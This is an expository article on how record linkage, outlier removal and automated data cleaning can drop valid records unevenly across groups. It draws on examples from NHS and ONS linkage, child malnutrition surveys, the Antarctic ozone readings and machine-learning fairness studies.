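A match rate means little unless we know how many records should have matched. In *An approach to linking education, social care and electronic health records*, Downs, Ford and colleagues (2019) tried to link 35,509 young patients of a South London mental health service to England's national school database. Exact matching on names, date of birth and postcode found 60.2% of them. Looser rules, with manual checks, found another 22.3%, leaving 17.5% unmatched.

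Many of those patients had no school record. The database covers state schools, which about 91% of local pupils attend, so it leaves out children at private schools or taught at home. Others had already left school when the service first saw them at 16 or 17. About 30% of patients first referred at 16 to 18 went unmatched, compared with 10% of those first referred at 7 to 11. Downs and colleagues could not tell patients who had no record from those missed through linkage errors, though they thought private and home schooling accounted for at most 10% of the sample.

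Some of the remaining non-matches were probably errors. About 10% of patients went unmatched when the clinic had an address from around the date of the annual school census, compared with about half when it had only the least suitable kind of address. After adjustment for such factors, the odds of a match were 35% lower for Asian patients and 18% lower for Black African patients than for White patients, but about the same for Black Caribbean patients.

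These gaps had little effect on the study's main result. Patients with a diagnosed mental disorder had 13% higher odds of missing more than a fifth of school. The figure stayed the same after Downs and colleagues gave extra weight to matched patients who resembled the unmatched ones. Such weighting can correct only for characteristics recorded in the file.

Jewell, Broadbent and colleagues (2020) had a better way to check in *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome in a data linkage*, because the same mental health service kept its own record of deaths. Of its 265,300 patients, 93.7% matched to national hospital and death records. The other 6.3% included people who had opted out of sharing their data for research and planning. The NHS deliberately removes their records and does not tell researchers who they are, so nobody outside the NHS can calculate the true error rate.

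About 5.3% of White patients and 6.7% of Black patients went unmatched. Jewell and colleagues then compared the causes of higher mortality in the linked data with those in the service's own records, and nearly all the estimates were similar. For schizophrenia, the odds ratio for death was 1.08 in the service's records and 1.05 in the linked data. Only the first was statistically significant, so a researcher judging by significance alone would have reported different findings from the two datasets, although the estimates barely differ.

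### National evaluations since 2023

ONS (2023) checked about 463,000 people from the 2021 Census and a follow-up survey against its Demographic Index, a file built from health, education and benefits records. Fewer than 1% did not link. Of those, 52% were born outside the UK, compared with 23% of the whole sample, so people born abroad were about 3.6 times as likely to be unlinked as people born in the UK. ONS warns that these figures are not official statistics, should not be used for decisions and come from a sample that does not represent the whole country.

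Some of the non-matches here were also correct. Among the unlinked US citizens, 64% lived in two districts with American air bases. Military families there generally have their own health care and schools, so ONS did not expect to find them in British administrative data.

The same census comparison in *Linking of the 2021 Census to massive linked administrative data* shows that the index had wrongly split 2.3% of people across several identities and wrongly merged 0.3% with other people. Splitting was about eight times as common as merging.

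Another ONS project linked the whole 2021 Census to the NHS's patient register, using 37 exact or near-exact rules followed by probabilistic linkage. ONS reports that 95.75% of census records linked. From its figures, the rate works out at about 97% for people who identified as English, 91% for Black people and 85% for Chinese people. Pakistani people's records linked slightly more often than average. ONS suggests two reasons for the gaps. Recent migrants may not have registered with a doctor, and the method probably handles Western names better, even though the team had added a list of common non-English nicknames.

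ONS also estimates that the process found 99.99% of the true matches, even though 2.4 million census records remained unlinked. This is partly because reviewers looked for missed matches only among pairs that the probabilistic software had compared and rejected, so a true pair that the software never compared could not count as missed. The unlinked records also include people who are not on the NHS register, and the estimate does not show how many records were unlinked for each reason.

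Gaps have been larger in other linkages. *Ethnic differences in COVID-19 mortality in the second and third waves* reports that when researchers linked the 2011 Census to NHS registers, the odds of a record failing to link were 4.1 times as high for Chinese people as for White British people, and 5.8 times as high for people in the "Other" group. In a long-running study that follows a sample of people from census to census, ONS found more failed links among students, unemployed people, people over 80, residents of communal buildings and the "Other White" group. The people at risk therefore include more than ethnic minorities in the usual sense, and many of them move often or have recently arrived.

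American evidence is harder to interpret. For *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), reviewers judged 62,000 pairs of records from Indiana. Linkage was less accurate for newborn screening records than within the state's main health network for Asian, Black and White patients, so the quality of the database mattered for all three groups. The size of the racial gap is unclear because the abstract gives the lowest share of true matches found in any racial group as 85%, but the results section gives 58%. The comparison by race also leaves out pairs in which either record lacked a race or the two listed different races, and those pairs may well have had the worst data.

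### When two people become one record

A missed match often leaves a trace, such as an unlinked record that can be counted. A false match is harder to notice because the merged record looks like it belongs to one ordinary person. Analysts usually receive linked files without names or addresses, to protect privacy, so they cannot check whether a record combines two people.

During the census project, ONS removed about 1.07 million records as duplicates. Many people appear twice in a census, such as students and the children of divorced parents. Reviewers estimated that 96.93% of the removals were correct, which would mean that about 33,000 of the removed records belonged to someone else, with an uncertainty range of 15,000 to 69,000. ONS removed these records only from the linked research file and published no breakdown by ethnic group.

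People with common names are more exposed to this kind of mistake. Suppose 300 people share a full name and have dates of birth spread evenly over 50 years. They form 44,850 possible pairs, and there are about 18,260 possible dates, so two or three pairs will also share a date of birth. If 3,000 people share the name, about 246 pairs will. A name that is ten times as common produces about a hundred times as many coincidences, so any rule that relies on names and birth dates puts communities with few surnames at a disadvantage.

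A wrong match between voter registrations can stop an eligible person from voting. American states compare their rolls because people who move often stay registered at their old address, and someone with two registrations could vote twice. The Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck programme looked for registrations in different states with the same name and date of birth. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, estimated that about one in 4,000 voters cast two ballots in the 2012 presidential election, though errors in the voting records may mean that the true rate was lower. They also found that a proposal to cancel the older registration in each matching pair could impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. Those legitimate votes could come from people who share a name and birth date with a stranger, or from people who have two registrations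 and vote only under the older one.

Drug-safety agencies face the same trade-off when they merge reports of side effects. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report one reaction, and if nobody merges the reports, the drug looks more dangerous than it is. But reports about different patients can be nearly identical, as when many people of the same age receive a vaccine at one clinic on the same day. Suppose six of them develop a rare heart problem, and the agency investigates once it has five such reports. If its software mistakes two pairs of reports for duplicates, only four remain and the agency does not investigate.

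### Letting weights vary by group or hospital

Unequal errors arise partly because most probabilistic systems use the same m and u for everyone. In the earlier example, m for surnames was 0.95. If offices spell names from the woman's community so inconsistently that surnames agree in only 70% of true pairs, a disagreement is weaker evidence against a match and should subtract 1.7 points instead of 4.3. With that change, the pair with the surnames Hsu and Xu scores 23.1 and passes the threshold of 23.

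Accurate weights can also make linkage stricter. If the community has few surnames, so that two strangers share one 5% of the time, agreement on surname adds 3.8 points instead of 8.9. A woman from this community who moves but keeps her surname then scores 15.7 instead of the 20.8 she would get with the general weights. This protects people with common surnames from false matches, but it may cause more missed matches unless the agency has other identifiers to compare.

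In *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources*, Harron, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in a simulation based on 30,000 English hospital records. They calculated separate weights for 36 combinations of age, sex and ethnicity and, in another version, for each of 388 hospitals. Age mattered a lot because 83% of infants' records had no postcode. A missing postcode therefore lowered the match weight less for infants than for older children.

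The true readmission rate in the simulation was 8.8%. All methods had to keep false matches to 1%.

| Weights | Estimated readmission rate | Estimate when errors in NHS numbers clustered with other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| By age, sex and ethnicity | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| By hospital | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Matching with the ordinary weights found 79% of true matches, compared with 97% when the weights varied by age, sex and ethnicity. The underestimate with the ordinary weights was largest for Mixed, Asian and Black patients, so comparisons between ethnic groups would have been wrong too.

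These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate what an agency could achieve. The simulation used the true answers to set both the weights and the threshold, and agencies rarely have those answers. Oddly, the ordinary weights also gave the same 7.4% whether 30% or only 0.5% of NHS numbers were missing or wrong. Nearly complete NHS numbers should help a great deal, so the size of the improvement may depend on how the simulation was built.

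A newer approach adjusts weights for features of the names. Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues, in *Mitigating Ethnoracial-Based Linkage Bias with Feature and Frequency-Aware Methods*, tested it by adding errors to 8.7 million North Carolina voter records. It narrowed the gaps in missed matches between racial groups but modestly increased false matches. That tradeoff may be good for a study of hospital readmissions, where a missed match hides a patient's return, but it would be worse for a state that cancels voter registrations when two records match.

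## Removing outliers and implausible values

Analysts may still delete a complete and correctly linked record because one of its values looks too extreme to be true. Their rule for identifying outliers largely determines how many valid records they delete along with the errors.

### Three common rules

Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, applied three widely used rules to five datasets about people. The simplest flags any value more than 3 standard deviations from the mean of its column. Another uses the quartiles Q1 and Q3, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. The distance between them is the interquartile range (IQR), and the rule flags any value

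**below Q1 − 1.5 × IQR or above Q3 + 1.5 × IQR**

If a column follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve and contains no errors, the standard-deviation rule still flags about 0.3% of the values and the quartile rule about 0.7%. Extreme values inflate the standard deviation, which widens that rule's limits, but they barely move the quartiles.

The third rule, the isolation forest, examines whole records instead of single columns. The software takes a random sample of records, picks a field at random and splits the sample at a random point within that field's range. It keeps splitting each part in the same way until every record is alone or it reaches a maximum number of splits, then repeats the process with many other samples. A record in a crowded part of the data takes many splits to isolate, while an unusual one takes few. Its score is

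**score = 2^(−h / c)**

where h is the average number of splits the record needed and c is the number expected for a sample of that size. For samples of 256 records, c is about 10.2. A record that needs 10 splits therefore scores about 0.5, and one that needs only 4 scores about 0.76.

The analyst must also choose a cut-off, usually by setting "contamination", the share of records assumed to be wrong. The software then flags that share, starting with the highest scores. Guha and colleagues set contamination at 0.01, which flags about 1% of a file however many errors it contains. Researchers sometimes apply a fixed share without such software. *Factors associated with body mass index in children and adolescents* excluded the top and bottom 0.5% of heights and weights at each study centre, which removed 1,391 children and 3,712 adolescents. That rule excludes the tallest children at a large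 centre even if its staff measured everyone accurately.

### A small group with different values

Suppose 95% of the people in a file have values with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The other 5% have a mean of 80 and the same standard deviation. Both groups follow a normal curve, and every value is correct.

The whole file has a mean of 51.5, a standard deviation of 11.9, and quartiles of 43.7 and 58.0. The rules then have these effects.

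| | 3 standard deviations | 1.5 interquartile ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Values kept | 15.7 to 87.3 | 22.1 to 79.6 |
| Large group deleted | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Small group deleted | 23% | 52% |
| Small group's share afterwards | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Small group's mean afterwards | 76 | 72 |

The two rules delete only 1.2% and 3.0% of all records, but 97% of the first rule's deletions and 87% of the second's come from the small group. Both rules also delete that group's highest values, so its remaining records look more like the majority's. The true gap between the groups is 30 points, but the gap measured after cleaning is 26 under the first rule and 22 under the second.

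The standard-deviation rule deletes the largest share of records from the rarest groups. If the small group made up 20% of the file, its values would widen the limits so much that the rule would delete only about 1% of the group, compared with 44% if the group made up 1% of the file.

Real groups often differ by much less than three standard deviations, and then these rules treat them more equally. In datasets on income, credit and heart disease, Guha and colleagues did not find sufficient evidence that outliers were generally more common among disadvantaged groups, defined by sex, race and age. However, automatically repairing the outliers tended to make models less accurate. The rules are more likely to remove a disproportionate share of a group's records when the group is defined by something that directly shifts the value, such as a disease that raises a laboratory result.

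### People who judge records by eye

Human judgement may not solve the problem. In *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026) asked 51 people, many of them data scientists or software developers, to make cleaning decisions about small tables modelled on Canadian census data.

One table contained two unusual but valid records, a software engineer in Nunavut earning $112,000 and a woman managing construction in Yukon. Of the participants, 31 (61%) flagged at least one of them. People who flagged such records gave a median confidence rating of 5, compared with 4 among all participants. Participants then saw which records an expert had flagged. Of the 46 who changed at least one answer, 31 moved towards the expert's view.

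In another table, 29 participants (57%) flagged a record with harmless formatting, either "BACHELORS" in capitals or an income without a dollar sign. When a volunteer's income was missing, 34 (67%) left it blank instead of entering zero, which means complete-case deletion could later remove the record. But participants showed little sign of blindly trusting software, since only five changed their answer to match a model's suggestion that a teacher's highest qualification was probably high school.

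Finally, 24 participants (47%) merged the records of "Li Wei" and "Wei Li". AbdElazim and colleagues designed these as two different people and treat the merge as a bias, which seems too harsh because a careful person might also have merged them. Chinese names put the surname first, and many people reverse the order in English. Both people were ethnically Chinese, they earned almost the same ($72,000 and $71,000), and their job titles, HR manager and people operations lead, mean nearly the same thing.

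The formatting result also needs a caveat, because participants had to flag anything "incorrect or suspicious" and a cleaner may reasonably want to fix inconsistent formatting. The file loses a valid record only if someone deletes the record instead of correcting it.

The 61% result for unusual records is more relevant, but AbdElazim and colleagues tested it against an assumed tolerable rate of 10%, not against how often people flagged ordinary records. People asked to find errors in a tiny table may also expect to find some. The sample was small, the cases were constructed, and the study did not measure effects on a real dataset or model. It supports the idea that people mistake unusual records for wrong ones, but it does not estimate how often they do so at work.

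### Malnourished children

Child nutrition surveys are often meant to count the children with extreme values. Staff weigh and measure a sample of children, and analysts convert the measurements to z-scores, which show how many standard deviations each child is from the average. Both the average and the standard deviation come from the World Health Organization's (WHO) growth standards. A child with a weight-for-height z-score below −2 is wasted, meaning dangerously thin, and one below −3 is severely wasted.

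Before counting these children, analysts exclude values that look like mistakes. The WHO's 2006 rule excludes weight-for-height z-scores below −5 or above +5. SMART, a survey method popular with aid agencies, normally excludes values more than 3 z-scores from the survey's own average. The SMART rule is still in use, for example in *Improving case-detection of wasting among under-five-year-old children in Ethiopia* (2026).

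*Effect of nutrition survey 'cleaning criteria' on estimates of malnutrition prevalence* (Crowe, Seal and colleagues, 2014) compares five sets of cleaning criteria, applied to data on 163,228 children from 21 national surveys. The SMART criteria always excluded the most records and the WHO's 2006 criteria the fewest. In Burkina Faso, for example, SMART removed 12.5% of children and the WHO criteria removed 4.1%. The estimated prevalence of severe wasting was 0.4 to 3.9 percentage points lower under SMART, depending on the country.

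The choice of cleaning rule can greatly change the number of children a health service plans to treat. Crowe and colleagues calculated that India would need to plan for 10.4 million cases of severe wasting a year if the data were not cleaned, 8.7 million under the WHO rule and 6.5 million under SMART. In nine countries, SMART removed every potential case.

If a survey's average z-score is 0, the lower SMART limit is −3, which is also the threshold for severe wasting. The rule then deletes the record of every severely wasted child, however carefully staff weighed them.

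The same thing can happen at the upper end of the scale. UNICEF warns in *Outliers and biologically-implausible values in population-based anthropometric surveys* (2026) that where the average is low, the upper SMART limit may fall close to or below 2, the threshold for overweight. The upper limit for India's 2015–2016 survey was 2.10 in Harkare, Corsi and colleagues' *The impact of improved data quality on the prevalence estimates* (2021), so an analyst using it would miss almost all overweight children.

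### Are the extreme values real?

Crowe and colleagues could not determine which of the excluded children had correct measurements. Grellety and Golden (2018), in *Change in quality of malnutrition surveys between 1986 and 2015*, argue that most values outside the SMART limits are errors and that keeping them exaggerates malnutrition. They examined 1,843 surveys, most from Africa. Under the WHO rule, 42.5% of the surveys from 1986–1996 had a weight-for-height standard deviation above 1.2, which they regard as a sign of poor measurement. That share fell to 6.4% in 2007–2015, after agencies had adopted better training and automatic checks. Results under the SMART and WHO rules also moved closer together.

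That is good evidence that many of the earlier extremes were mistakes, because better measurement would not make real ones disappear. Grellety and Golden add that in a well-run survey the SMART rule removes too few true values to affect the results much. This is reasonable for wasting as a whole, but not for severe wasting where the average is 0. With a standard deviation of 1, only about 0.13% of children there would be severely wasted, and the rule would remove all of them. In a country with 10 million young children, that is about 13,500 children.

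A wide spread of values can also be real, and the file alone may not show which explanation is right. Suppose the average is −1 and the true standard deviation is 1, so 2.3% of children are severely wasted. If careless weighing increases the standard deviation to 1.2, the survey's estimate rises to 4.8%. Applying SMART lowers it only to 4.2%, still far above the true figure, because most of the errors lie inside the limits. If the wider spread is real, 4.8% was correct and applying SMART made the estimate worse.

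This uncertainty can affect whether a government declares an emergency. In Namibia, the WHO rule suggested an abrupt rise in wasting between 2013 and 2016, according to *Nutritional status of children under 5 years old in Namibia*. Another method, PROBIT, showed only a small increase. Methods like PROBIT calculate prevalence from the average and an assumed spread, as UNICEF's *Statistical analysis of anthropometric survey data to estimate or predict malnutrition prevalence* (2026) explains. They are less sensitive to measurement errors, but they could miss a real crisis that affects only the poorest children and leaves the average almost unchanged.

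The clearest evidence that cleaning rules remove real extremes comes from US studies that either followed children over time or used surveys in which staff had verified extreme values on the spot. UNICEF reports that a substantial proportion of the values labelled implausible were probably valid, especially high weights. In response, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention raised its upper limits in 2016. Its limit for weight-for-age is now 8 z-scores, compared with 5 under the WHO rule.

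There is less evidence about which children's records are removed. UNICEF worries that premature babies and children with disabilities may be removed, partly because the WHO based its standards on healthy children born at term, but it lists the question as one for future research. In India, SMART removed about 12% of records and lowered estimated wasting by more than two percentage points. Harkare and colleagues found that the flagged children were younger than the rest but similar in sex and household wealth, so the loss did not fall mainly on girls or the poor.

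*Undernutrition and Feeding Difficulties Among Children with Disabilities in Uganda* (Makhoul, Muhumuza and colleagues, 2026) reports on 428 children at a rehabilitation hospital who had disabilities or conditions that can lead to them. The WHO limits flagged at least one z-score for 19 of the children. Nobody knows how many of the flagged values were correct. Length is difficult to measure in children with stiff joints, and staff could not measure it in 46 children who could not straighten their legs or stand unassisted. Children with disabilities may therefore have more real extreme values, more errors and more missing values than other children.

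### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole is often used to warn against deleting outliers, but many versions of the story are wrong. In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large springtime fall in ozone over their station at Halley Bay. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone there since 1978. According to the Lawrence Hall of Science's teaching page *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA had missed the fall because its computer was programmed to ignore readings outside the expected range.

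Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team, disputed this in a letter printed in The IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). The software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, because no reliable reading that low existed before 1983, but it never threw them out. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) give a technical reason for the caution as well in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The software relied on 21 standard ozone profiles with totals from 200 to 650 units, and it could not reliably process readings far outside that range.

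The team processed the data for October 1983 in mid-1984 and noticed the jump in flagged readings within hours. As guides to data cleaning recommend, it then compared the readings with an independent source, a ground station at the South Pole. The satellite readings were correct, but the station had mistakenly reported normal ozone, about 300 units, because its operators had used the wrong wavelengths.

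Better data from the South Pole confirmed the satellite's readings in October 1984. In December the satellite team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, but Farman's paper came out first. The British group had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm its low readings. The letter went to a NASA centre that did not run the satellite instruments, and nobody seems to have forwarded it to the team that did. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know?*, blames the delay more on poor communication than on overconfidence in algorithms.

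Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls an earlier clue that came from plotting where the software had failed on satellite data from 1970–71. Failures caused by very low ozone were concentrated over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour in 1978 without reaching a conclusion. Such a cluster suggests a real phenomenon but doesn't prove it, because random noise also affects readings more when the sun is low, as it is near the poles.

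The software treated a real extreme as a probable error. But NASA kept the flagged readings, so the mistake caused a delay of months and no data was lost. The team could extend the standard profiles to lower ozone levels, process the same readings again and map the hole.

### Domain limits and source documents

A domain limit comes from knowledge of the subject, not from the other values in the file. UNICEF gives the example of a child recorded as 9.0 cm long instead of 90 cm. A rule that excludes impossible lengths catches this mistake, and it treats a valid value the same way whether 1% or 20% of the file resembles it. Such limits take almost no effort to apply once experts have agreed on them.

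Plausibility limits work badly when they exclude values that are rare but possible. *The Patient Outcomes Research To Advance Learning (PORTAL) Network*, which describes a large set of American health records, treated adult heights below 4 feet as implausible, although some adults with dwarfism are shorter than that. The project excluded 6,954 of about 6.26 million people because they had no plausible height, weight or body mass index (BMI), but we can't tell from that total how many had correct measurements. Wider limits would keep more people with rare but correct measurements, but would also let through more errors.

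The best way to check a possible but suspicious value is to measure again or consult the original document. In a survey of children, staff can do this easily while the child is still present, and electronic forms can prompt them to, but later it may be impossible. In *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children*, the researchers removed 19 records with contradictory answers about pain because they could not resolve the contradictions without the original forms. They kept 20 children with implausible BMIs in the main analysis, then repeated it without those children to see whether the implausible values affected the results.

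Checking old records takes far more work. In a file of 100,000 people like the two-group example, the standard-deviation rule would flag about 1,200 records and the quartile rule about 3,000. At ten minutes per record, one person would need about five weeks to check the first set or twelve weeks to check the second, and every flagged value would be correct. Guha and colleagues describe checks against bank or medical records as expensive and time-consuming, and privacy law may restrict access to those records. For many public datasets, such checks are impossible because the publisher has removed the details that would connect a record to a person.

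## How automated cleaning changes the fairness of trained models

Losing some unusual but valid records may do little harm if a model trained on the remaining data works as well for every group as one trained on all the data. Researchers check this by training models on cleaned and uncleaned versions of the same data and comparing them. Guha and colleagues compared 26,400 models this way, using the three outlier rules described above and detectors for missing values and wrong labels.

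### How the comparison worked

The five datasets were Adult, a set of Californian census records that other researchers had proposed as its replacement, two files on borrowers, and one on heart patients. In each, the model predicts yes or no, and "yes" benefits the person, for example with a good credit rating or priority for medical care. Guha and colleagues compared men with women, white people with everyone else, and older people with younger ones. They also compared what researchers call intersectional groups, which here meant people privileged on two characteristics and people disadvantaged on both, such as white men and Black women.

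The software automatically filled in missing values, replaced outliers with the column's mean, median or most common value, and flipped labels that looked wrong. For each combination of dataset, repair and type of model, Guha and colleagues compared 100 scores from the repaired data with 100 from the uncleaned data, and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant.

Like Simson and colleagues, they measured the equal opportunity gap, but they also measured the predictive parity gap, which is the difference between groups in the share of a model's positive predictions that are right. Borrowers who would repay a loan care mostly about equal opportunity, because it reflects how often the model wrongly turns people like them down. A bank cares more about predictive parity, because a wrong positive prediction means a bad loan.

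### Whose records the detectors flag

Only missing values were generally more common in disadvantaged groups. This was true in four of six comparisons by a single characteristic and two of three intersectional comparisons. Outlier results were mixed and depended heavily on the detection rule. The label-error detector flagged a larger share of the privileged group in most comparisons. Some detectors flagged implausibly many records, up to 51% of one group.

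Guha and colleagues offer two possible explanations for these results. Errors may be spread evenly across groups, or some groups may have more errors but the detectors miss more of them. They suspect that current detectors mainly find the kinds of error that affect the majority. They point out that a blank is the only error software can detect with certainty, and also the only one for which they found a disparity. They could not settle the question because none of the five datasets has a verified correct version.

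Label-error detectors can miss most errors. Larson and Leach checked all 40,000 test pages in RVL-CDIP by hand and found that 11.8% had a wrong or doubtful label. Confident learning estimated that only 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong, depending on the model it used, and with default settings it found less than a quarter of the errors. But scanned pages do not belong to demographic groups, so this result cannot show whether detectors miss more errors in some groups than in others.

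### What the repairs did to fairness

The table shows how often each repair in Guha and colleagues' study significantly widened or narrowed a gap. In the remaining cases, the gap did not change significantly.

| Repair | Gap | Single characteristic: wider / narrower | Intersectional groups: wider / narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing values | Equal opportunity | 37.0% / 14.8% | 22.2% / 27.8% |
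| Filling in missing values | Predictive parity | 22.2% / 30.6% | 5.6% / 51.9% |
| Replacing outliers | Equal opportunity | 48.7% / 3.7% | 33.3% / 0.9% |
| Replacing outliers | Predictive parity | 23.8% / 14.8% | 16.7% / 21.3% |
| Flipping labels | Equal opportunity | 4.8% / 81.0% | 0% / 100% |
| Flipping labels | Predictive parity | 47.6% / 33.3% | 66.7% / 33.3% |

Replacing outliers had the worst results. It widened the equal opportunity gap in 48.7% of cases, narrowed it in only 3.7%, and made models less accurate in nearly half. The quartile rule worsened fairness in about 42% of cases, compared with 28% for the standard-deviation rule. Guha and colleagues think this is because the quartile rule wrongly flags more records.

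Flipping labels made models more accurate in over 60% of cases and usually narrowed the equal opportunity gap, but it widened the predictive parity gap more often than it narrowed it. Guha and colleagues' interpretation is that the models made favourable predictions more readily. This made the groups more equal in how often deserving people were missed, but it also gave more favourable predictions to undeserving people in the privileged group. There were few label tests, so the 81.0% is 17 of 21 cases and the 100% is 12 of 12. The software did not flip labels in the test data, so any wrong labels there were still treated as correct.

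How filling in missing values affects fairness depends on the measure and the groups being compared. When Guha and colleagues compared groups by one characteristic, filling in blanks widened the equal opportunity gap more often than it narrowed it. For intersectional groups, it narrowed both gaps more often than it widened them. But it also tended to widen the demographic parity gap, which is the difference in how often each group receives a positive prediction. An analyst who reports only one of these figures could make the same repair look good or bad for fairness.

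The way the software fills blanks also affects fairness. For fields such as occupation, treating blanks as a separate category improved fairness in 35 cases, compared with 18 for other methods. A blank can carry information. In the Californian census data, for example, people under 18 have no occupation listed because the question does not apply to them. A model can learn this from a separate category, but not if the software fills in the most common job instead.

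In 53 of 60 combinations of dataset, group, error type and fairness measure, at least one cleaning method did not worsen fairness, but a method improved both fairness and accuracy in only 17. An analyst would still have to find that method, and Guha and colleagues note that the usual selection procedures maximize only accuracy.

### Repairing records is different from deleting them

The software replaced outlying values and kept the rest of each record, so the 48.7% figure does not measure the effect of deleting the records of people with extreme values.

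In the missing-value experiments, even the "uncleaned" baseline involved deletion, because most models cannot handle blanks. Guha and colleagues deleted incomplete records from its training data, as fairness researchers often do, and filled in the blanks in its test data. The experiments therefore compared filling in blanks with deleting incomplete records, and they did not show that deletion is worse. When groups differed by one characteristic, deletion more often gave the smaller equal opportunity gap.

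Guha and colleagues also removed incomplete records before the outlier and label experiments. Missing values were usually more common in disadvantaged groups, so for some of those experiments this step probably removed a larger share of these groups than of others.

In *Automated Data Error Cleaning Impact on Federated Learning Utility and Fairness*, Sudlow, Naline and Bouchenak (2026) tested deletion directly in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. They applied 21 cleaning methods to two sets of census records, a survey of medical care, patient measurements and readings from motion sensors. These records are similar to administrative data, though most were collected for statistics or research.

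| Outlier rule | Treatment | Fairness worse | Fairness better | Performance worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartile | Replace with mean | 66% | 27–28% | 65–68% |
| Quartile | Delete record | 41% | 57–58% | 76% |
| Standard deviation | Replace with mean | 46–48% | 38% | 42–45% |
| Standard deviation | Delete record | 38% | 56–57% | 65–67% |

Under both rules, deleting outliers improved fairness more often than replacing them did, contrary to the idea that deletion does more harm. This is possibly because replacement creates false records. If a rich investor's capital gains are replaced with the average, the record shows a person with ordinary finances and an unexplained high income. Deleting the record keeps the model from learning that false connection.

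But deletion also reduced performance more often. A gap between groups can narrow because a model gets worse for the group it used to serve best. Fairness improved while performance fell in 30% of all the comparisons Sudlow and colleagues made. The percentages show how often a measure changed, not by how much.

The statistical tests were probably too lenient as well. Each compared 100 pairs of measurements, but the pairs came from the last 20 rounds of only five training runs, by which point the model had largely settled. Such measurements are not independent, which may explain why so few of the changes in fairness (6% to 10%, depending on the measure) counted as insignificant. Guha and colleagues' tests have the same problem to a lesser degree, because their 100 models came from 20 random splits of the data.

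Deleting records with wrong labels and flipping their labels had similar effects. When Sudlow and colleagues used confident learning on each organisation's own data, both methods improved performance in at least 95% of cases. Deletion improved fairness in 49% of cases and worsened it in 44%, while flipping improved it in 43% and worsened it in 49%. Their baseline also deleted incomplete records from the two census datasets, so the comparison does not measure the effect of keeping those records.

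### How label-error detectors work

Most label-error detectors flag records whose label conflicts with a model's confident prediction. Guha and colleagues used cleanlab, a software library based on the method introduced in *Confident Learning* (2019).

The software trains a model on part of the file and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. It repeats this with different parts until every record has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. This matters because models can memorise the wrong labels they train on. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained image classifiers until they reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels in their training data. Comparing those models' predictions with the labels then revealed at most about 1% of the errors.

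The software then sets a threshold for each label. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes this threshold as the average probability that the model gives a label among the records that carry it. Suppose a bank labels past loans "repaid" or "defaulted", and the threshold for "repaid" is 0.90. If the model gives a loan labelled "defaulted" a 0.95 probability of having been repaid, the software counts the label as a probable error.

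A confident model can still be wrong, especially about unusual people. Suppose most borrowers with irregular incomes default, but a few fishing crews in the file also have irregular incomes and always repay. A model that has learned only the general pattern will predict that the crews default, and the detector will flag their correct labels as errors. Deleting those records removes the evidence that fishing crews repay. Flipping the labels is worse, because it adds false evidence that the crews default.

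A similar problem affects rare labels. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, explain that models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They tested a detector on text messages that simple keyword rules had labelled as spam or legitimate. About 90% of the messages were legitimate. The five labels that the detector rated most suspicious were all "spam", and three of them were correct.

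Chibane and colleagues found the same pattern across 19 text and tabular datasets, including census data. As they deleted the records with the most suspicious labels, rare classes shrank faster than the datasets overall. The difference disappeared after they calibrated the models, adjusting the predicted probabilities to match how often each class really occurs. A few dozen extra labelled records were enough for calibration to help. But these results concern rare classes, such as spam, and a detector that treats classes equally may still flag demographic groups at different rates.

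Detectors may also flag more labels in groups whose outcomes are more varied. In Adult, about 30% of men and 11% of women are high earners, according to Sudlow and colleagues. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would contradict the labels of all these high earners, even if every label were correct. Real models do better, but the same effect could partly explain why Guha and colleagues' detector flagged privileged groups more often. If so, the extra flags do not mean that those groups' labels contain more errors.

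### How many wrongly flagged records are hard cases

In *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a cleaner mistakes hard but correct examples for errors. They corrupted between 5% and 40% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave 90% of the corrupted images a random wrong label and turned the rest into strange composites. The cleaner scored each image on whether similar images had different labels, how far the image was from the centre of its cluster, and how hard it was for a model to learn.

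Chen and colleagues defined a hard clean image as an uncorrupted image that ranks among the most difficult 20% of images with its label. They then calculated what share of the clean images that the cleaner removed (its false positives) were hard.

| Images corrupted | Hard clean images as a share of false positives |
|---|---|
| 5% | 53.3% |
| 10% | 73.8% |
| 20% | 12.0% |
| 40% | 0.12% |

At 5% corruption, at most about 21% of the clean images could count as hard, so hard images were at least 2.5 times as common among the false positives as among all clean images. This supports the view that cleaning mostly removes difficult examples by mistake when errors are rare.

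The scoring is partly circular, though, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They defined "hard" with a measure of learning difficulty closely related to one the cleaner uses to flag images, so some overlap was inevitable. An independent measure of difficulty would be a fairer test. The result also depends on the cut-off for "hard". At 5% corruption, hard images make up 18.2% of the false positives if "hard" means the top 10%, and 81.3% if it means the top 30%.

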